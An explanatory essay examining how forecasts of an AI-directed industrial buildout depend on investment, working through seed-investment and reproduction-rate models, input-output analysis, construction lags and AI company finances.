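# Investment assumptions in forecasts of AI-directed industrial buildout

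## What an industrial buildout is and where money enters the forecast

In an AI-directed industrial buildout, AI systems direct the construction of robots, factories, power plants and mines. The buildout begins with the first large investments and ends when the machines mostly reproduce themselves. No such buildout exists today, but forecasters argue that once AI can do most of the cognitive work in an economy, it can also run the machines that do the physical work, and that physical output could then double every year or two instead of every few decades.

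That forecast involves two growth rates, which Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, separates in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The first is the maximum rate an automated economy reaches after its machines, mines and power plants have settled into the proportions that suit growth. The second is the rate at which it can grow from the equipment that exists now. Money mostly affects the second, because someone has to pay for the first robot factories out of an economy that is producing other things.

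### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. The first stage is human labour under AI direction. Workers wear phones or cameras, and AI systems watch the work, give advice in real time, and use the same data to reorganise whole plants. They guess at gains of a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs, or about tenfold altogether. The guess is loose, partly because the factor of three is the present gap between top firms and the average, and it is not obvious that every firm could close that gap at once.

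When human workers directed by AI reach their physical limits, further demand pays for robots that can replace them. Once robots and other machines can do every physical task, including making more robots, the whole set of factories can copy itself, with each factory producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. A robot that assembles robots still needs motors, gears, steel and electricity, so money spent on the assembly hall achieves little if nobody has paid for the gear plant. In their models, economists call the part of the economy that can produce and expand without human labour the autonomous sector. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doublings of its robots would take around a year each.

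The last stage in the note consists of much smaller machines, on the reasoning that small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days. This stage is the most speculative part of the note. It also matters least for funding, because by then the buildout would be supplying its own capital.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial buildout to start later and move more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software. Data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, and millions of robots take years to make, whereas a trained AI system can run as millions of copies at once. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks the gap between AI's skill at remote work and at physical work will be small, because an AI that can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, already has the spatial reasoning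 and real-time control needed to operate a machine. He agrees that the machines will take time to build. If so, AI companies could earn a great deal from software well before there are many robot factories to spend it on.

### The arithmetic of reinvestment

The growth argument relies mainly on three terms. The savings rate is the share of output that an economy invests instead of consuming. The capital-output ratio is the value of machines, structures and equipment divided by the value of what they produce in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, it was about 2, according to the official figures that Davidson and Hadshar use. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and equals about 0.69 divided by its continuous growth rate.

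If we ignore wear and tear, capital grows at the savings rate divided by the capital-output ratio. At a ratio of 2, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years, while one that saves all of its output grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

No country does this already because the ratio would not stay at 2. Extra factories need extra workers, and without them the new machines stand idle. Binder notes that the US consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, and with it the reason for saving so little. By his calculation, a fully automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

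### Valuation, revenue, cash and real output

People discussing who could pay for the first factories tend to confuse four quantities that differ enormously in size. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and its figures are a convenient example.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put Anthropic's valuation at about $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day, up from about $1.5 trillion at the issue price. The company received none of that roughly $250 billion increase. Buyers paid $81.3 billion in the offering, less than 5% of the valuation. Anthropic may have received less than that, because the plan included shares from existing holders, and the company would get none of the proceeds from those, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei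 Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised an even smaller share of its reported valuation, less than 1%, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

Revenue is what customers pay for the product. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the September quarter, spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and lost $567 million after all operating costs. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to the press reports collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These companies have already spent their revenue on costs such as chips and electricity, so a forecaster can't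 also count it as money for building robot factories.

Free cash is what remains after a company has paid its running costs and its capital expenditure, meaning its purchases of long-lived assets. Profit and loss figures are a poor guide to free cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was a charge that involved no payment. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, accounting rules counted the rise in the notes' value as a loss. Over the same months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, before capital expenditure, according to the research firm Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. OpenAI, by contrast, is expected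 to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

Real output is the goods and labor that the money can buy, such as tonnes of steel, machine tools, transformers, and weeks of a construction crew's time. A factory can be built only with these, and the amount available does not rise just because someone has more money to spend.

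### What money can and cannot do quickly

Suppose machine-tool makers sell 100 machines a year at $1 million each. A wave of investment doubles total spending on machine tools to $200 million, but the makers can raise production only to 110 machines within the year. The average price rises to about $1.8 million, and buyers spend twice as much for 10% more machines. Robot builders may still do well if they outbid car makers and food processors for most of the 110, but their gain then consists largely of machines that those other industries would have bought.

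Binder expects that at the start of a buildout, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would therefore rise at first, although people associate robots with abundance. Higher prices would also bring idle factories back into use and plausibly draw more human workers into them. So money would increase supply somewhat even early on, but the larger increase would come only after the new machines had been used to make more machines.

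The limit's tightness depends on what the economy produces now. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder notes that the US makes a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and raw metal. Existing assets provide limited help. The country has about $50 trillion of them, but much of that is housing, shops and hospitals, and breaking up old capital for reuse saves a few months at most in his model. He also finds that raising the savings rate above about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods are by then expanding as fast as they physically can. The 70% figure is imprecise because the model assumes a perfect planner and today's production methods, but it seems hard to dispute that some such ceiling exists.

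Anthropic has already faced a version of the problem in computing. Its filing describes customer demand above its available computing capacity, and in the September quarter it secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. The Tribune reports this as the main reason the company went from an operating profit to a loss. Chips available at short notice mostly already exist, so much of the premium presumably bought Anthropic priority access to them and added little to the world's supply.

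### Three pools and a chain

The money for a buildout could come from AI revenues, from capital markets or from states.

AI revenues are the easiest source of funding for the companies that have them, because those companies don't have to persuade outside investors, but only the free cash is available. Capital markets, which include share sales, bonds, loans and leases, can supply much larger sums based on expected profits. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares in the autumn of 2026, and that SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. It also reports that investors grew more cautious as borrowing costs rose.

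States can tax and borrow, and unlike the other two pools, they can also order industries to change what they make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that governments in the Second World War redirected whole industries and had car plants converted to make military vehicles. A government that does this does not need to outbid anyone, but it still cannot use machine tools that have not been built.

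The pools overlap, so adding them up counts some dollars twice. Observer describes a planned $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares to business partners that included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Some of these firms supply the computing that Anthropic buys, so part of the money counted in the capital-markets pool can be counted again as a supplier's AI revenue.

Several further steps separate any pool of money from a working factory, and a forecast can go wrong at each. In an example with invented figures, if the owners of $100 billion in new funds put 10% into physical automation and the rest into computing, robot plants and their suppliers get $10 billion. If the rush has raised equipment prices by a quarter, that $10 billion buys what $8 billion would have bought before. At a capital-output ratio of 2, the finished plants produce $4 billion of output a year. They produce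 nothing during the construction lag, the time between spending on capital and its first output. Denain and Rivière put this lag for a factory at six to nine months in China when money is plentiful, and at two years or more in most Western countries.

The share of investment that a forecast assigns to physical automation deserves particular suspicion, because current AI spending is heavily tilted toward computing. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with much of the spending extending as far as 2045, and substantially all of it is for computing and related infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure may be power supply, which a robot economy would also need, but very little of it can be robot factories.

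Whether investors move money along this chain depends partly on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A loan at 6% when people expect 2% inflation costs 4% in real terms, and a new factory has to earn more than that to be worth building. In Binder's example, the interest rate would barely matter, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour covers its price in six weeks. That calculation excludes electricity, repairs and idle hours, and it assumes today's prices for both the robot and the labour. Competition for components would raise the robot's price, and a large supply of robots would lower the value of its work. Both would lengthen the payback time, which would make the interest rate matter more.

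### When the buildout starts

Forecasts use different markers for the onset, the date the buildout begins. A financial analyst might choose the first large investment, which shows up early in company accounts. An engineer might wait for the first mass-produced robots that can do most manual jobs. Binder prefers to watch energy, which he regards as probably the best single proxy for the size of the economy because everything needs it and its production is slow to expand. He still insists that there is "no single 'economy doubles' milestone".

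The choice of marker can shift the buildout's start date by years, even for the same investment path. One path in Part 2 assumes that all equipment runs day and night, new capital works as soon as it is paid for, and full automation is available from the outset. If that path begins on 1 January 2030, the buildout starts that day by the investment marker. Machinery output doubles within months, and the output of utilities, mainly electricity, doubles after 2.4 years, in the spring of 2032. The robot population passes 20 million around year four, so using that number as the sign of mass production would put the start at about the beginning of 2034. A threshold of one million robots would give an earlier date.

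Denain and Rivière's scenario starts instead with a surge in demand for capable robots at the end of 2027, and ordinary human managers and workers run the factories. Much of 2028 then goes into building capacity, and they consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. The first investment in this scenario comes a year or more before mass production on almost any definition.

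Some forecasts use a marker from economic statistics. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years or less. Binder's path doesn't show when growth would pass that threshold, because he measures physical quantities and chooses not to convert them into GDP. He argues that goods would become so cheap that the prices used in any conversion would lose their meaning.

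## A one-equation model of seed investment and the first doubling

A growing autonomous sector works rather like a savings account that receives deposits each year and earns compound interest. Binder opens his second post on the transition to an automated economy with a toy model of this kind, before a much more detailed calculation. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and readers can see where the money enters.

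### How the equation works

The autonomous sector begins with no capital. Each year the existing economy diverts a fixed share of GDP into it, which is the seed investment, and the sector reinvests everything it produces beyond the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Let K be the value of the sector's capital, Y the GDP of the existing economy, s the seed investment as a share of GDP, and g the reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an automated economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Then

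dK/dt = gK + sY

The left side is the yearly growth of the sector's capital. On the right, gK is the growth that the sector pays for itself, and sY is the money from outside. Starting from zero capital, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Differentiating this gives sY·e^(gt), which equals gK + sY, as it should. Total output has doubled once the autonomous sector produces as much as the existing economy, whose output the model holds constant. That takes capital worth kY, where k is the capital-output ratio. Setting K equal to kY and solving for time gives the date of the first doubling:

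t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

The seed share appears only inside the logarithm, while the reproduction rate also divides the whole expression, and most of the model's implications about money follow from this difference.

### The ceiling on the seed share

Binder takes 13% as a rough upper bound for s, based on current US investment. Gross private domestic investment is about 18% of GDP. About 13% of GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing, and most of the remaining investment is in software and research. The rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that a robot factory doesn't need.

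This bound is generous because much of the 13% replaces buildings and machines that are wearing out, and some of it is new homes. Diverting all of it would slowly run down the existing economy, yet the model keeps Y constant. If only 4% of GDP could be diverted without that happening, the first doubling would take 6.4 years instead of 4.5, using the values of g and k in the next paragraph. However, the share could also exceed 13%, because imports could add to it and factories that now make consumer goods could switch to making machinery, although switching takes time.

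With a reproduction rate of 0.6 a year and a capital-output ratio of 3, the formula puts the first doubling at 4.5 years for a seed share of 13% and 12.5 years for a share of 0.1%. Binder reports about five years and about twelve years, respectively. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the two shares are about $4 trillion and $30 billion a year.

| Seed investment, share of GDP | Dollars a year | First doubling at g = 0.3 | at g = 0.6 | at g = 1.2 |
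|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | about $4 trillion | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | about $300 billion | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | about $30 billion | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.01% | about $3 billion | 30.3 years | 16.3 years | 8.7 years |

### Why a tenfold cut in funding costs under four years

In the column for g = 0.6, each tenfold cut in the seed adds about 3.8 years, which is the time the sector needs to grow tenfold on its own (the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, divided by 0.6). Halving a small seed adds one doubling time, or about 14 months.

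The sector soon stops depending on outside investors. Its own reinvestment overtakes the outside money after 14 months, whether that money is $4 trillion or $3 billion a year, because a smaller seed produces a proportionally smaller sector. By the first doubling, nearly half of the capital can be traced to money invested in the first year. If investors on the 0.1% path stopped investing after two years, the first doubling would be delayed by only about seven months.

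Total outside investment varies much more than the date. A 13% seed adds up to about $18 trillion over 4.5 years, while a 0.1% seed adds up to about $400 billion over 12.5 years. Both paths end with autonomous capital worth three years of today's GDP, or more than $90 trillion, most of which the sector has built from its own output.

Binder's conclusion that the doubling time depends only weakly on the invested share, s, is right in proportional terms. But plausible values of s run from a fraction of a percent to 13%, a factor of more than a hundred, and the first doubling moves by eight years over that range. That is a large difference for someone asking whether a buildout transforms the economy in the early 2030s or around 2040.

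The gap between the two paths also depends on how the start of the buildout is defined. If it starts with the first large investment, both paths start on the same day. If it starts when total output grows by 30% a year, the threshold Davidson used for the world economy, the 13% path starts after 3.8 years and the 0.1% path after 12.1. On the 0.1% path, the autonomous sector would produce only 1% as much as the existing economy after almost five years, and 10% after 8.7 years. From the first doubling on, however, the paths look nearly the same, and the second doubling takes less than two more years on either.

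### Why the reproduction rate matters more

Raising the reproduction rate g from 0.6 to 1.2 shortens the time to the first doubling on the 0.1% path from 12.5 years to 6.8. With g still at 0.6, investors would have to raise the seed about thirtyfold, to 3% of GDP, to get the same result. The reproduction rate matters this much because it applies to every round of reinvestment, while a larger seed only raises the starting amount.

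The range from 0.3 to 1.2 roughly matches Binder's own estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which he derives from official tables of what each industry buys. His estimates run from 0.33 a year, if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate and plants keep their present hours, to 1.26, if every plant runs every hour of the week. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines' ability to copy themselves matters most. In their analysis, fully automating production alone would sharply raise growth, but automating research alone might not.

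Seed investment matters more when the reproduction rate g is low. A tenfold cut in the seed delays the buildout by 7.7 years at g = 0.3 but only 1.9 years at g = 1.2. Someone who expects robot factories to reproduce slowly therefore has more reason to worry about who will fund them.

Funding also affects g, though the equation does not show this. The model assumes that the sector reinvests all its net output, so its funders receive no dividends before the first doubling. On the 0.1% path they would wait more than twelve years. If they took out half of the net output each year, g would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the wait would increase to 22.7 years. Governments and investors who can sell their shares at a higher price might tolerate long periods without a return, but lenders who expect regular interest payments would not.

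### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the first robot doublings with two rough calculations, not a sector-by-sector model. Both calculations assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct it. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

Their first calculation starts from a capital-output ratio of about 2 for US manufacturing, which means a factory takes about two years to produce its own value. The ratio comes from $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022. The Forethought page prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, though it doesn't affect the ratio. US GDP was about $26 trillion that year, and manufacturing is roughly a tenth of it. The appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives Binder's total for all US private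 plant and equipment as about $27 trillion, and a fifth of that is a believable share for manufacturing.

They then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The calculation also leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they expect day-and-night operation to outweigh this. They also guess that very capable AI management could shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Their result is roughly one year or less, mostly because of this last guess. Even without it, continuous reinvestment would reduce the doubling time from two years to 1.4.

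The $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturing, though, and leaves out the capital of the industries that supply factories with ore, electricity and construction work. A set of factories that copied itself would have to copy the mines and power stations too. It would also have no use for much of what manufacturing produces, such as food and medicine.

The second calculation starts from a humanoid robot's earnings. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI direction makes it twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They put current prices at $30,000 to $150,000, which would give a payback time of six weeks to seven and a half months.

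A payback time of five months does not mean that the robot population doubles in five months. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of the building and machines over perhaps ten years. If the robot population is to double in one year, new factories have to earn back their cost about ten times faster, so this charge rises about tenfold. Factories also now take one to two years to build, and building them within weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years.

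Their check on that point contains a small error. They write that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, while factory costs are only five times higher, but two years is 4.8 times as long as five months. The conclusion still holds because the factory is only part of what a robot costs. They settle on one to two years, then cut this to about a year or less by assuming that AI would remove the cost of human office work from robot construction.

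The two calculations agree, but only after large adjustments, down from two years in one and up from five months in the other, so they could easily have ended further apart. Davidson and Hadshar claim only that the answer is on the order of a year, not a month or a decade, and they put less weight on the robot calculation. A one-year doubling time corresponds to g = 0.69, which in the seed equation puts the first doubling at 4.1 years for a 13% seed and 11.1 years for a 0.1% seed. If the true doubling time is two years, the figures become 6.3 and 20 years. For a poorly funded buildout, then, a factor-of-two error in the doubling time shifts the first doubling by about nine years.

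They also expect the growth rate to rise with experience. They estimate from past cost declines in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If they are right, the seed equation underestimates growth because it keeps g constant. It's unclear how soon experience would speed up a new autonomous sector, because the sector's first few doublings would add very little to what the world already knows about making motors and steel.

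### Testing the assumptions

The model represents all capital as a single quantity, K, so it counts a dollar of chip-making equipment the same as a dollar of warehouse and can't represent a shortage of one component. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one commenter suggested that leading-edge chips could be the main bottleneck because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, but he said he had not investigated it in detail. The seed equation can't settle the question because it gives the same doubling date with or without a chip shortage.

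The same simplification also makes the model too pessimistic in one way. Capital that adds 60% to itself each year produces net output worth 60% of its value. But the model calculates when total output doubles using the existing economy's ratio, at which capital yields output worth only a third of its value. If the model counted the autonomous sector at its own net output, the first doubling would come at 3.6 years for the 13% seed and 11.5 years for the 0.1% seed, about a year earlier in each case. One can defend using the existing economy's ratio on the grounds that a machinery-heavy sector would need more capital before it could supply what people buy today.

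The model also assumes that spending becomes productive capital at once, which is a more serious simplification. Suppose instead that every dollar, whether from outside or from the sector's own output, takes one year to become productive, and that 0.6 is the growth rate without any delay. Growth then settles at about 0.4 a year. The first doubling moves from 4.5 years to about 7.6 with a 13% seed, and from 12.5 to about 19.5 with a 0.1% seed. A one-year lag postpones the doubling by far more than a year because it delays every round of reinvestment. This calculation may exaggerate the problem, since 0.6 could already include some delay. Part 1 arrives at 0.59 for plants running day and night, after allowing one month for equipment, six months for structures, and higher costs for mining and energy.

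Long lags also limit the gains from better machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains that once the lag is as long as the doubling time, it largely determines the growth rate, and more productive capital speeds growth only marginally. Buyers who want a reproduction rate of 1.2 therefore need fast construction as well as good robots.

The model also assumes that the autonomous sector starts with no capital, which matters mainly when the seed is small. If capital worth 3% of GDP, or about $1 trillion, were ready to join the sector on the first day, the 0.1% path would reach its first doubling in 7.6 years instead of 12.5, while the 13% path would reach it less than three months sooner. Some automated warehouses, robot plants and power stations would presumably qualify, but their value to the sector depends on whether they can help make more capital. A warehouse that ships clothes,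 for example, mostly can't.

The last assumption is that full automation exists on day one. Some tasks would resist automation, and a sector that still needs human workers can't grow by copying itself alone. Binder argues that this is a limited obstacle. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This assumes that they can learn the remaining work and are willing to move to where it is, and that AI will automate the other nineteen tasks. The forum post introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objects that his analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same objection applies to the seed equation, which takes the necessary technology as given.

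### A late start

The logarithm softens the effect of a cut in funding, but not the effect of a delay. If funding begins two years after full automation becomes possible, the first doubling and every later one are delayed by two years. In the formula, the starting date is added to t.

Binder regards a few years of slow adoption as negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do human cognitive work arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when forecasting the calendar year of the buildout, but on the well-funded path, a two-year delay lengthens the time between that AI's arrival and the first doubling by almost half.

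A larger seed can make up for a delay only if the planned seed was small. After a two-year delay, a planned seed of 1% of GDP would have to be raised to about 3.4% to reach the first doubling on the original date. A planned seed of 13% would have to be raised to 52%, four times Binder's ceiling.

Real funding would probably build up over time rather than start at its full level and stay constant. A seed that grows with AI revenue would fall somewhere between a small early seed and a large late one. The equation gives a rough estimate of how much larger a late seed must be to match an early one. With g at 0.6, investors who put in $30 billion a year from the first day would reach the first doubling at about the same time as investors who waited eight years and then put in $4 trillion a year.

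## Sector-by-sector models of the transition

The one-equation model treats a dollar of capital the same whether it is a lathe or a block of flats. But an economy needs machines to build machines, and the United States has relatively few machine makers. Binder therefore tracks 71 industries separately in his main calculation, as the economy moves from today's mix of output to the mix that grows fastest.

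### Input-output tables and the reproduction rate

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other industry. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and Binder notes that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how quickly American industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union, a question similar to the one considered here.

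The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. This takes years, so the latest tables describe 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds.

A hypothetical economy shows how such tables yield a growth rate. To make $1 of machines a year, a factory needs $1 of installed machines and 20 cents' worth of electricity. A power station needs $5 of installed machines to produce $1 of electricity a year. Raising machine output by $1 a year therefore takes $1 of new machines in the factory and $1 in the power station, which must supply the extra 20 cents of electricity. If nothing wears out, nobody consumes anything, and electricity output stays at one-fifth of machine output, every $2 of installed machines produces $1 of new machines a year. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.5 a year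 and doubles in 1.4 years.

With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation, called the material balance:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital, B(dx/dt) is the new capital that growing industries need, and c is household consumption. To find the fastest possible growth, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g, so that dx/dt = gx. Then

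(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix. Only one set of proportions between industries solves this with every industry producing something, and the g that goes with it is the reproduction rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

With the 71-industry tables, Binder gets a reproduction rate of 0.57 a year if labor costs nothing. The rate falls to 0.53 when industries must pay for the robots and data centers that replace their workers, and rises to 0.71 when all plants also run day and night. The matching doubling times are about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0 years. More detailed tables with 398 industries give slightly higher rates of 0.61, 0.56 and 0.79, but they make the transition calculation impractically slow.

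Having to build the robots and data centers that supply labor barely changes the growth rate, because they are a small part of what a fast-growing economy has to build. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centers 0.5%. Longer working hours change the rate more, because the same plant then produces more. They don't reduce the materials needed per unit of output, though, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore whether the mill runs one shift or three.

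These rates assume that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels as it does now. Binder calculates that building the capital for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves, and that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In the 398-industry version, full electrification at projected 2030 costs lowers the day-and-night rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

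Rates for other rich countries are similar. Binder found no reliable data for China, where much of a buildout might happen, but he expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese production relies more on labor.

### The starting mix

The reproduction rate describes an economy whose industries already have the right proportions. The US economy is a long way from that, as these figures from Part 1 show:

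| Industry | Increase in share | Share at maximum growth | Share of output now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 times | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 times | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 times | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 5.8 times | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Construction | 4.1 times | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 times | 6.2% | 1.8% |

Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because they use today's prices, which would shift a lot as the economy changed. Still, machinery is about 1% of output, a very small base for an expansion that depends on it.

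### How the planner decides

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines a planner who controls the whole economy and decides at every moment how much each industry produces and which industries get new capital. A computer then solves for the plan that yields the most growth.

The planner cannot have any industry produce more than its existing plant allows, and can raise that limit only by investing. The planner may leave a plant idle, which makes sense if running it would use up valuable inputs to make something nobody needs.

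The planner must also satisfy the material balance for every good separately, so a surplus of one good can't make up for a shortage of another. The amount of each good available for investment is what remains after supplying other industries, replacing worn-out equipment and meeting household consumption. A new power station needs construction work, machinery and electrical equipment in roughly fixed proportions, so whichever is scarcest relative to need limits how many stations the planner can start.

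Binder holds household consumption at today's level, with the same basket of goods, so living standards neither fall nor rise until he relaxes this rule in later tests. He also keeps net exports at their current level, so the country can't import extra machine tools to speed up the first years. In a boom, the US would presumably buy a lot of machinery abroad. That would help the US but not the world as a whole, which has nobody to import from.

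The planner's goal is to make the economy as large as possible at the end of the period, in the fastest-growing proportions. A real government or investor would want something in particular, such as electricity, weapons or houses, so this goal seems to assume the answer. Binder justifies it with the turnpike theorem, which the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow set out in 1958. Under the theorem, a planner with almost any distant goal does best to move the economy into its fastest-growing mix, let it grow there, and switch to the desired goods at the end. A driver on a long trip similarly does best to head for the motorway, even if it lies in the wrong direction, and leave it only near the destination.

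A hypothetical example shows how much time a country can save by expanding its machine factories first. Suppose a country makes $10 billion of machines a year and wants new power stations that require $500 billion of machines. If it sends every machine to the power stations, the job takes 50 years. Suppose instead that it first uses all its machines to equip more machine factories, where each $1 of machines produces $1 of machines a year. After 3.9 years of building only machine factories, it makes about $500 billion of machines a year. It can then equip the power stations in one more year, for a total of 4.9 years.

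The formal statement of the model is in an appendix. Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text.

### Why electricity is slowest

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. The following table shows a scenario in which full automation becomes available on day one and the planner starts investing immediately. New capital works as soon as the planner pays for it, and only the need to maintain today's consumption limits saving.

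| Utilities output | Free labor, present hours | Priced labor, present hours | Priced labor, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In Binder's model, output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because these industries are small enough for the planner to double them with a modest share of the country's construction and machinery. Electricity takes longer because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output elsewhere to redirect toward it, and because power stations need a great deal of capital for each dollar of electricity they produce. All other industries also need energy while this capacity is being built. Binder finds that energy production can't double in the first two years, even in the most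 favorable case.

Running plants day and night brings the first doubling forward by 1.9 years but shortens the second by only about half a year. The first gain is larger because existing plants can add night shifts straight away, but only once. By the third doubling, the economy has almost reached the fastest-growing mix, and with day-and-night operation that doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the 1.0 years that the reproduction rate implies.

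The first doubling can therefore take a long time even when the reproduction rate is high. On the planner's best path, electricity output rises slowly for roughly the first three years after full automation, so an observer could easily mistake this slow growth for a failure of the forecast.

### Savings rates and construction lags

Binder uses a savings rate to cap investment at a fixed share of output, and households consume the rest. The planner invests less than this cap if investing the full amount would push consumption below today's level.

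The model also includes a construction lag. The planner uses up steel and labor as soon as a project starts, but the new capital appears only after the lag. No projects are under way at the start, so the first new capital arrives one full lag later.

The lag averages about half the time it takes to build a factory because, as Part 1 explains, builders commit materials gradually. The first steel is committed a full construction period before the factory is finished, and the last machine only shortly before. A half-year lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, and a one-year lag to one that takes two years. Most factories today take one to two years, while the best large projects take about six months.

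The following table gives the time utilities output takes to double, and the additional time it takes to double again. All plants run day and night.

| Savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3.3 |

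Binder regards four to five years as the most plausible range for the first doubling. Each month of lag delays the doubling by more than three months. Cutting the lag from a year to six months brings it forward by about a year and a half, while raising the savings rate from 30% to 50% brings it forward by roughly a year.

Raising the savings rate from 50% to 70% of output shortens the transition by only about two months, and raising it above about 70% doesn't shorten it further. When people give up restaurant meals and holidays, they free cooks, kitchens and hotels, which can't make turbines. The industries that can make turbines are already expanding as fast as they can, so the extra saving leaves more capacity unused elsewhere.

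A low savings rate slows growth for longer than the one-equation model suggests. In that model, a small seed delays the first doubling but barely affects later growth, because the autonomous sector reinvests everything it makes. In this model, the savings rate applies to all output for as long as the economy grows. With no lag, an economy that saves 30% takes 1.4 years longer to complete each of the first two doublings than one that saves more than 70%. If the owners of the first robot factories spend most of their profits, the total delay keeps growing.

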